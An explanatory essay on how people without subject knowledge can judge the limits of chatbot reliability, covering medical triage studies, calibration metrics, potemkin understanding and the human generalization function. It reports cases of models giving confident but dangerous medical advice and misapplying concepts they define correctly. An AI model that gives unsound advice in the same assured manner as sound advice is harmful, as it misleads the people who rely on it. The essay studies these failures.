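# How non-experts can tell where an AI system's reliability ends

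## Judging an answer one cannot check

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Most people encounter one as a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and ask it about medicine, law, money or car repairs, often because they do not know the subject themselves. A non-expert, for a given answer, is someone who cannot judge it from their own knowledge of the subject. The chatbot's answers usually read well, including most of the wrong ones. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied, often through experiments, whether non-experts can still tell where a system stops being reliable.

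Two conversations from one experiment show the difficulty. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave members of the British public medical scenarios to act out in late summer and autumn 2024, and had most of them consult a chatbot about what to do. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly develops a very severe headache. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a potentially fatal bleed into the space around the brain. Two participants asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about this scenario, and *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, quotes both exchanges. The first participant described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark,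 quiet room, fluids and an over-the-counter painkiller. The second participant had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", also with a stiff neck and an intolerance of light. GPT-4o named meningitis and brain haemorrhage as possible causes and told this participant to go to the emergency room.

The two messages were similar, but as Bean and colleagues point out, only the second participant mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Doctors treat sudden onset as a warning sign, so there was a medical reason for some of the difference in advice. But a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is worrying even without a sudden onset, and the study's physicians listed meningitis among the conditions relevant to the scenario. The first participant had also read that the headache was sudden but left this out, presumably without knowing how important it was. In CNA's *Health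 advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a longer version of the same article, Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says that picking out the important elements of a case takes experience. Bean asks there whether this is the user's job or partly the model's, since a model can ask questions.

Neither participant could have told from their own reply alone whether its advice was sound. The reply that recommended a dark room opened with sympathy, named a common cause, listed sensible measures and closed with the usual advice to see a professional if the symptoms persisted. No sentence in it was plainly false. The reply that recommended the emergency room was worded just as confidently, and it would have looked the same to someone with an ordinary migraine who didn't need to go. To recognize the danger in the first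 reply, a reader needed either medical knowledge or to see the second reply, and the first participant had neither.

### How a model produces its answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. After "Try resting in a dark, quiet", nearly all of the probability falls on "room". Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to make the tokens that did come next in that text more probable. This tends to make true statements probable, because facts recur in what people write, but no step in the process checks whether the finished sentence is true. Some systems, including Command R+, another model in the Oxford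 study, first search for documents and use them when writing. This gives them better material, but they still generate text in the same way.

A model that has had only this training continues text and converses poorly, so developers train it further, commonly with human ratings. People compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first so that its replies score higher. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including its directness, sympathy and orderly advice. Anyone can see a reply's tone, but raters can reward accuracy only as far as they can recognise it. Developers now also train on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code, but a program can rarely check advice about a headache at home. Because training on ratings changes the whole model, its right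 and wrong answers share the same manner. One of the Oxford participants explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Because models choose tokens partly by chance, the same message can also draw different replies, so two single conversations cannot show how much the wording mattered. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that nobody knows why such subtle changes had so large an effect. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. The researchers rewrote clinical cases in a more colourful or more anxious tone, or changed or removed the patient's gender, then put each version to five models three times and took the majority answer. They kept only the cases in which the rewriting did not change the physicians' majority recommendation.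 On those cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points, and that of two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, fell by 13.0 and 14.2. Wording does therefore affect the advice, though for GPT-4o much less often than one might expect from the haemorrhage pair.

OpenAI has since phased out the version of GPT-4o in the study, and a spokesperson told the New York Times that its successors answer health questions significantly better and ask follow-up questions about six times as often. But newer models still give advice early. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, sent the vague opening messages of four invented patients to one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the twelve first replies contained home care advice before the patient had answered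 any questions. All three models responded to "chest hurt" with warnings and questions. They responded to a misspelt message about vomiting and possible food poisoning with standard home care advice for an upset stomach, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines. Later messages revealed that this patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. Once patients stated a dangerous plan, the models corrected it eight of nine times. Four cases, each run once per model, are too few to estimate a failure rate, and early advice does no harm in many cases. But the pattern resembles the haemorrhage pair, with more caution after an alarming phrase than after a mild one.

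### Hallucination, reliability and reliance

The best-known kind of failure is hallucination, in which a model presents a false or invented statement as fact. In one Oxford conversation, a model told a participant in Britain to call an American phone number with digits missing. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) attributes hallucinations to the way models optimise the probability of a sequence of tokens. Not every failure is a hallucination, however. A non-expert who checked only for invented facts would have accepted the reply "You might be experiencing a migraine", which is hedged and defensible, but the person who acted on it could have died.

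Reliability is how often a system is right over a stated range of questions, so it doesn't apply to a single answer. Any reliability figure has to come with its range, because the same model can do well on one task and badly on a similar one. When Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full text of their scenarios, it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time but chose the right level of care only 64.7% of the time. A user who had heard only the first figure would not have known how far to trust the model's advice on whether to call an ambulance.

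A user can fail by overreliance, which is following a system's answer when it is wrong, or by underreliance, which is rejecting the answer when it is right. The participant with the migraine advice would have overrelied by going to bed, and the other would have underrelied by staying at home. Both errors happen in practice, and Science News reports that participants in the Oxford study sometimes ignored correct diagnoses from the chatbot. Ryser and colleagues, following an older model of trust in machines, write of overtrust and undertrust, which are attitudes, whereas reliance is what a person does. Whether an act counts as overreliance or underreliance depends on whether the answer was right, so neither term implies that the user was careless. Someone who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 overrelies when they follow its one wrong answer, though doing so may have been reasonable.

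### Calibration and discrimination

To avoid both errors, a user needs some sense of how likely each answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied participants who mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. The participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Such estimates can be good or bad in two separate ways.

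Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a person gives 70% to a hundred answers and seventy of them are right, the person is well calibrated at that level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins of equal width by the confidence they received, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

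$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B*<sub>m</sub>| is the number of answers in bin *m*, conf is their average confidence, and acc is the share of them that are right. A score of zero means perfect calibration. The measure treats too much and too little confidence the same.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which has a simple reading: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and the AUC is the probability that the right one received the higher confidence. With *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones,

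$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{R\,W}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{W}s(C_i,C_j)$$

where *C*<sub>i</sub> is the confidence in the *i*th right answer, *C*<sub>j</sub> the confidence in the *j*th wrong one, and *s* is 1 if the first is higher, one half if the two are equal and 0 if it is lower. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties. Counting a tie as one half puts a person who cannot tell the answers apart at 0.5, the level of guessing. Perfect discrimination is 1.

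Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. User A gives every answer 60% confidence. All ten answers fall into one bin, where average confidence equals the share right, so A's ECE is 0. A's AUC is 0.5, because all 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied. User B gives 90% to each right answer and 70% to each wrong one. B ranks every pair correctly, so B's AUC is 1. But B's confidence is off by 0.1 on the right answers and by 0.7 on the wrong ones. If the bins are narrow enough to separate the two groups, B's ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34.

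Which user is better off depends on the task. If each has time to check four of the ten answers, B checks the four with the lowest confidence and catches every error. A has no reason to choose one answer over another, and four random picks catch 1.6 errors on average. Now suppose they can't check any answers and must decide whether to act on each one. Acting on a right answer gains one point and acting on a wrong one loses two, so acting is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. A, who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right, acts on none and scores 0, having rejected six right answers. B puts every answer above the threshold, acts on all ten and scores 6 − 8 = −2. A user with B's ranking and accurate probabilities would act on only the six right answers and score 6. B's problem is easier to fix, because B only needs to be told that the answers at 70% keep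 turning out wrong. Telling A the model's overall score wouldn't help, because A already knows it.

People who generally trust or distrust chatbots give every answer about the same confidence, which fixes the AUC at 0.5 however high or low that confidence is. Someone who starts by trusting all ten answers at 90%, then reads about hallucinations and drops to 60%, cuts their ECE from 0.30 to 0 but still cannot point to one wrong answer. Even the improved calibration is luck unless the person knows how reliable the model is on questions of this kind. In a subject where the model gets nine in ten right, the same 60% confidence gives an ECE of 0.30 again, this time because it is too low. Adjusting trust to the stakes does not help either. High stakes are a good reason to demand more confidence before acting, but they do not make any particular answer more or less likely to be right. One of the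 192 people whom Ryser and colleagues surveyed reported making this adjustment, trusting the information fully where a mistake would not matter and at 70 to 80% where it had to be correct.

Applying the same correction to every answer does no better when a system errs in both directions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues found ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for medical questions, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that called only for care at home. A user who assumes every reply understates the urgency by one step will catch some of the missed emergencies but send still more people with minor complaints to a doctor. One step is also not always enough. This rule would have sent the Oxford study's participant with the bleeding brain to a routine appointment with a general practitioner, which is one step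 above self-care on the study's five-point scale.

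## What separates competence from its simulation

When no fixed correction works, a user may ask the more general question of whether the chatbot understands medicine at all. That is different from asking whether its next answer will be right. People easily confuse the two questions because understanding and accuracy usually go together in humans. A doctor who understands headaches usually gives better advice about them than someone who has memorised a leaflet. In a machine, understanding and accuracy can be completely unrelated.

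### A machine with every answer on tape

The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person, and tries to work out which is which. Block noticed that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which one party's replies are all sensible, and record the list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and prints the fourth. Its replies make sense whatever the judge types, but Block concludes that it "has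 the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers came up with all its replies, including any clever puns.

Block was attacking the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly. Sensible replies can still be false, but the example can be adapted to reliability if the team consists of experts who record only correct answers. The machine would then never be wrong within its hour, and it would still understand nothing. People, on the other hand, often make mistakes despite being able to understand. Block points out that people whose minds work normally misread sentences, get confused and lose interest.

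*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his diagnosis. It holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, and that its inner processes are irrelevant. This dispute is about what intelligence is and does not affect how often the experts' tape would be right.

The length of the tape matters more for real chatbots than for Block's argument, which he says requires only that the machine be logically possible. He assumes 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and about a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. No actual system can store an answer to everything people might ask, so a language model has to produce many of its replies by some process that generalizes from its training text to questions that text did not contain. A user needs to know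 how far that process generalizes.

Facts about how a system works inside can help predict where it will fail, if they are specific enough. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who knew his method could predict that he would be in trouble as soon as he had to play one of them alone. Knowing only that Jones doesn't understand chess would help much less, since that is equally true of a player who has memorised good replies to every common opening and would fail in different situations.

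The word "competence" causes confusion because it covers both questions. Cognitive scientists use it for what a system knows, and they use "performance" for what it does. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) credits the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. For someone who relies on a system, competence is better defined as reliability across the variations of a task that they would expect the system to cover. The machine with the experts' tape is competent in this sense for an hour, even though it lacks the experts' knowledge. A system simulates this kind of competence when its output looks competent but the system lacks the reliability that the output suggests.

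On this definition, imitation is not a fault in itself. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) goes further and argues that imitating the steps people take when they think through a problem can count as reasoning, because it can solve problems and produce new information. Users don't need to settle that question. Imitated steps are as good as any others if they lead to right answers across the whole range of a task. They become a problem when they no longer lead to right answers but still read just as well.

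### Indifference to truth and role play

Some philosophers say that chatbots produce bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech made without regard for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, but a student bluffing through a seminar does not. They argue that a chatbot does not aim at truth, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce likely and convincing text. People who hold this view tend to dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a lapse in a system that normally perceives the world correctly.

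A user who accepts this description of chatbots as having no regard for truth should stop looking for signs of sincerity or evasion, but should not infer that their answers are mostly wrong. A thermometer has no regard for truth either, and people rely on it. Training tends to make true statements probable, so a chatbot can do a good deal better than chance. The description also applies to everything a chatbot writes, so it cannot help anyone tell an invented reference from a useful criticism of a draft.

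Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives a narrower account, on which a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with claims it has not first assessed for truth. Fisher argues that models can do this but need not, given suitable guardrails, so the tendency depends on how a particular model is made. That seems right, and it means one would have to test each chatbot for the tendency rather than judge them all together.

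The other description comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and his co-authors. The paper compares a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre who has no fixed part. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and the model's next words could come from any of them. Each new token rules some of them out. Talking about role play lets people use ordinary words such as "believes" about a chatbot without supposing that it has a human mind.

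If this is right, the user's own messages help determine which role the model plays. Someone who writes like a doctor may get the reply a colleague would give, while someone who writes like a worried forum poster may get the comfort a forum would offer. Gourabathina and colleagues measured an effect of tone on clinical advice that fits this explanation, though it would fit others too. A model playing a doctor would also keep the same manner whether or not its advice was sound.

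Neither description includes an error rate. Asking a narrower question helps us get closer to one. If a model answers one question about a concept correctly, what can a user conclude about its answers to other questions about that concept?

### Why a short test works for people

We can often conclude a great deal about a person's understanding of a concept from a short test. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why, and why the same inference may fail for a model. Its first premise is that people misunderstand a concept in only a few, structured ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short test can therefore be enough if its questions catch each of the usual misunderstandings. The second premise is that the same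 test works for a model if models and people can misunderstand the concept in the same ways. The third is that they misunderstand it in different ways, which has to be tested by experiment.

The formal version starts with the set *X* of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each string that it treats as valid and 0 to each that it treats as invalid. One interpretation, *f*<sup>∗</sup>, is correct. *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can have, and *F*<sub>l</sub> the set that language models can have. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of strings for which

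$$\text{for every } f\in F_h:\quad \bigl(f(x)=f^{*}(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\bigr)\;\Rightarrow\; f=f^{*}$$

In words, a person who gets everything in *S* right must have the concept right. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation passes the same test and is still wrong somewhere:

$$f(x)=f^{*}(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S,\quad\text{but}\quad f(z)\neq f^{*}(z)\ \text{for some } z\in X$$

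Each such *z* is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades put up to look like real settlements.

Suppose people could have only three ideas of a haiku: that its lines have five, seven and five syllables, that they have five, eight and five, or that any three-line poem counts. Asking whether a poem of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku would then be enough to form a keystone set, because only a person with the correct idea would say no. Now suppose a model accepts poems of five, seven and five syllables unless they are about winter, which is an idea no person has. The model passes the test but wrongly rejects every haiku about winter, and each of those haiku is a potemkin.

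Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do (*F*<sub>l</sub> = *F*<sub>h</sub>). This condition is stronger than necessary, because a test also works if models have only some of the misunderstandings people have, or have strange ones that the test catches. To discredit a test, one therefore has to find models that pass it and then fail elsewhere, not just models that err in unfamiliar ways.

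The argument also limits what exam results mean. A model that correctly answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions can be expected to score about 95% on another sample from the same exam. The score doesn't show whether the model can use the same concepts in another task, although a human candidate's score would.

### What the seven models did

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, reasoning that a person who can define a concept clearly has understood it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% of them correct.

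The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. They classified examples, such as poems, games and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. They generated new examples under constraints, such as involving friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". They also edited examples, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then produced lines that did not, and when asked about them it said that they didn't rhyme.

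The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. A model that guesses between yes and no is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classifying to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the classifications were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, so the models made the fewest errors in classifying even though its rate is the highest.

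Results vary widely around the averages. Gemini 2.0 failed every game theory task that required it to generate an example, while Claude 3.5 failed none of the corresponding tasks on psychological biases. Each of these two results is based on about ten answers. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, had the lowest rate for classifying, at 0.47, and shared the highest for editing, at 0.52.

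By these figures, a correct definition was a poor guide to whether a model could apply the concept, because the models correctly defined nearly every concept, including those they then misapplied. Someone who hears a good explanation of the sunk cost fallacy and then expects sound advice about a failing business is generalising from one answer to another, as people would with a human adviser.

### The automated procedure

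Mancoridis and colleagues also looked for potemkins without human graders, first by testing whether models' judgments were consistent with their own examples. Nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, each wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate query, each model then judged whether each text it had written was an example. The rate of disagreement, doubled as before, averaged 0.22, which corresponds to about 11% of cases. The doubled rate was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for o3-mini.

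The main procedure began with questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model got one right, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error in it, and graded that. The researchers counted every unexpected grade as a potemkin. If the model rejected its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and either mistake reveals a misunderstanding. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, which corresponds to about 31% of grades. The researchers call this a lower bound because the procedure doesn't count wrong answers that the model accepts.

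This is a bound on mistakes in answering and grading together, so it doesn't tell a user how many answers would be wrong. In the paper's example, Claude wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong. A user who had asked the question would have received the right answer. The procedure also counts a potemkin when a model is asked to introduce a subtle error, fails to introduce a real one, and then rightly accepts the answer, though the failure may have had little to do with the concept. This makes the figure a less certain lower bound than the argument suggests.

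The two automated measures also rank the models differently. OpenAI's o3-mini rarely gave inconsistent answers about the 32 concepts but scored 0.66 on the MMLU procedure, while GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency and 0.46 on the MMLU procedure. If both measured depth of understanding, we would expect their rankings to agree more closely.

### How well the premises hold up

Research on arithmetic supports the first premise. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will calculate 52 − 38 as 26, and will make the same kind of mistake in other problems. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described such procedural "bugs" in 1978, and a few well-chosen problems can expose one. It is less clear that people misunderstand irony or naive cynicism so consistently.

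A correct definition is doubtful evidence of understanding, since people can also define concepts they can't apply, like students who recite a formula but can't use it. Mancoridis and colleagues raise this objection and respond by requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition. This longer test predicted later success only modestly better. But they credited a model with understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly, which is a strict standard. A model that is right 90% of the time on each question, independently of the others, gets all ten right only about 35% of the time.

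A more serious gap is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues judge "qualitatively" that humans who understood the concepts would not fail as the models did, and support this with examples they chose to make the point. Some of the tasks look hard for anyone. One was to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs so that it had a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in some cases without repeating a number. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse, and plenty of people who can define the term would get that task wrong. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the habit of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence "anthropofabulation". A fair comparison would take work because people tire and cannot set aside what they already know, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation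 of human performance* points out. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that models often define a concept and then misapply it, but not that they do so in ways no human would.

A system that fails in a way no human would may still have the relevant knowledge. Firestone gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. In experiments, infants stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, because they expected the floating object to fall. They may drop their toys because of poor motor control. Removing a physical obstacle can also show that an ability is missing. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in case only his vocal tract was keeping him from speech, but he still did not learn its grammar. Firestone advises removing such obstacles before drawing conclusions about what another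 mind, or a machine, knows.

GPT-4o's failed rhyme could be a case of this kind. Its later reply suggests that it had the information to recognise a rhyme but didn't use it while writing. A model writes one token at a time and can't go back over a line unless something prompts it to, so a chance to revise might have helped. This is a reasonable defence of what the model knows, but it does little to show that the model is reliable, because a person who asked for a rhyming verse still got one that didn't rhyme. However, a better procedure can remove this kind of obstacle without the model having to learn anything new.

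All the models in the experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026, but two newer studies test something similar. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) paired ordinary problems with "traps", altered versions where the standard method gives a wrong result. When a model could solve the ordinary problem, its failure rate on the matching traps ranged from 36% for the weakest of nine configurations to 3% for the strongest. Letting the models reason first always narrowed the gap between ordinary problems and traps but never closed it. The hardest traps moved a problem just outside the conditions where the usual method works, and in the clearest example, seven of the nine configurations made the same mistake.

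The other study, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), reports 69 falsified definitions that every model tested accepted as correct. In one, a standby element takes over when a failure occurs, without the requirement that the failure be in the primary element. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one other model rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model mentioned the flaw and accepted the definition anyway. Many human readers would also accept a definition with an omission like the standby one, so these counts are weak evidence that the models misunderstand in a specifically non-human way. They do suggest that producing a good definition and recognising a bad one are separate abilities, and that reasoning does not reliably connect them.

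The environmental science results also bear on the theory, and they are more encouraging. The researchers had worked out in advance which wrong numbers a shortcut would produce, and several models independently returned exactly those numbers. Models' mistakes may therefore follow patterns, even if those patterns differ from the ones in human mistakes. If so, subject experts could design short tests to catch the mistakes models tend to make, as examiners do for students. The experts would have to check those tests against each new model. Non-experts could use the results, but they would need experts to write the questions.

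## Why the limits of a model's reliability are hard to predict

Without a test written by experts, a user has to judge a chatbot by the answers they have already seen. Someone who has seen it explain a tax form correctly will probably ask it about their pension too. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the human generalization function. It determines which questions people ask a model, and the model's record in use depends on those questions as well as on its abilities.

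### From one answer to the next

Let *f* be a model, *x* a question and *f*(*x*) the model's answer, and let *t* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, scores the model by

$$\sum_{x} p(x)\,t(x,f(x))$$

where *p*(*x*) is the weight of each question in the test, the same for every model. In use, people choose the questions. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x*|*f*), the distribution of questions that people put to this particular model:

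$$\sum_{x} h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

People choose questions according to what they think the model can do. The belief *b*(*x*|*f*) is the probability a person assigns to the model *f* answering question *x* correctly. A person might, for example, ask only questions for which this belief exceeds some threshold. When the person sees how the model answers another question, *x*′, the belief becomes *b*(*x*|*x*′,*f*), which is called the human generalization function.

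Suppose someone thinks a model has a 60% chance of getting a fractions problem right, then raises the figure to 75% after seeing it do a long division correctly. If their threshold for trusting it is 70%, they will now trust it with fractions. Whether they should trust it depends on how the model's ability at division is correlated with its ability at fractions, which they have not observed. Accepting a good definition as proof that a model can apply a concept, the inference behind potemkins, is an extreme case of the same reasoning.

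### How a better model can have a worse record

Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models. Model 1 answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model 2 correctly answers every question about arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. Model 2 therefore can't score lower than Model 1 on any benchmark.

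Suppose a user learns that Model 1 can only do arithmetic, asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The user then sees Model 2 solve a multivariable calculus problem, concludes that it can do all of mathematics, and asks it 100 questions in each of three areas of mathematics. Model 2 is the better model, but it answers only 200 of the 300 questions correctly, or 67%, compared with 100% for Model 1.

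Whether the user is worse off with Model 2 depends on how harmful a mistake is, because Model 2 also gave twice as many right answers. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses *α* points, the user scores 100 with Model 1 and 200 − 100*α* with Model 2. Model 2 is better when *α* is below 1, but when *α* is 9, the user scores −700 with it. A user who knew about the gap would have asked Model 2 only the 200 questions it could answer, and would have scored 200 whatever *α* was. The user loses points because of a mistaken belief about what Model 2 could answer, though the same belief about a person would have been sensible.

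Vafa and colleagues also prove a general version. If one model gets right everything that another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, some pattern of questions will give the weaker model the better record. This is a modest result, since one can always imagine a user who asks the stronger model only the questions it gets wrong. It shows that the reversal is possible, but how often it happens depends on how people actually generalise, which the researchers studied with a survey.

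### What the survey found

Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. They did this for 15 pairs of questions, without being told which model had answered. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, the exam collection MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which is meant to be difficult for language models. The survey produced 18,972 judgements.

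Most random pairs of questions did not lead anyone to revise their beliefs. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages, and after each one they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, so that they could use more of them in the next stage. People generalise in fairly consistent ways, since the final model identified these pairs with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for one that used only whether the first answer was right.

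The rules people use to generalise from one answer to another are reasonable, at least for judging people. According to BERT's predictions, people revise their expectations more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, a model loses more credit for a hard chemistry question by getting an easy question about colour wrong than it gains by getting the easy question right. But a model's performance doesn't have to follow such rules. Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, answered a question about how households divide extra income between spending and saving, which raised respondents' expectations that it could do a short sum, but it got the sum wrong. In another pair of questions, it kept track of players' positions in a football match, then failed on a nearly identical problem.

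The result that attracted most attention concerns larger models. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models by how well people's beliefs, as predicted by BERT, matched the models' actual answers. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* for the belief, each answer earns

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b)=y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Confidence in a right answer earns credit, and doubt about a wrong one earns *α* times as much. The researchers divide the total by the highest possible score. As in the calculus example, someone who loses *α* points by a mistake should use the model only when its chance of being right is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. Three of the eight models scored as follows.

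| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, larger models can do worse on the questions people choose for them, because people become overconfident after seeing a few good answers.

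This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The gap between the best and worst models at the 99% threshold is 0.013, on 500 pairs of questions, and the beliefs are a small model's predictions of what people would think. No one in the study handed a task to a model. The measure also limits the conclusion, because at the 99% threshold wrong answers determine nearly all of the score (about 96% of the weight for a model that gets four questions in five right). The score is then roughly people's average doubt about the model's wrong answers, and it doesn't depend on how many there are. GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers than Alpaca, but people would have put a little over 60% confidence in the wrong answers of either model.

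The figures suggest that people were no better at judging which answers to doubt when the model was more capable. One reason to expect this is that a stronger model is more likely to get the first question right, which raises people's expectations for the second, including when the model is about to get it wrong. That would happen even if the stronger model's mistakes were no stranger than the weaker one's.

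The respondents saw only one answer before revising, and Vafa and colleagues point out that people may generalise better as they get to know these systems. Developers have also replaced all eight models, but the framework doesn't depend on them, and the kind of unevenness it describes already had a name.

### The jagged frontier

The term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues about an experiment with management consultants. Consultants who used GPT-4 did better work than those without it on tasks that suited the model, but they were less likely to reach the right answer on a business problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond it. The frontier is the line between what a system can and can't do. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on different sides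 of it.

A year later, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from several families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature. The larger models got more questions right but still made mistakes on easy ones, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could trust them. Zhou and colleagues called the newer models less reliable partly because they more often gave a wrong answer where an older model would have avoided the question.

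The models in both studies are now several generations old. Newer models are far more capable, but their reliability is still uneven across tasks. OpenAI measures how often its coding agents, which carry out multi-step work by running commands and writing code, complete its researchers' tasks without help. *Research acceleration* (2026), an OpenAI update from November, puts the estimated success rate at 79% for monitoring a model's training, 35% for launching it and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. An engineer might be able to explain the gap between the first two figures, but someone outside the field would have little reason to expect a system that is good at monitoring a training run to be bad at starting one.

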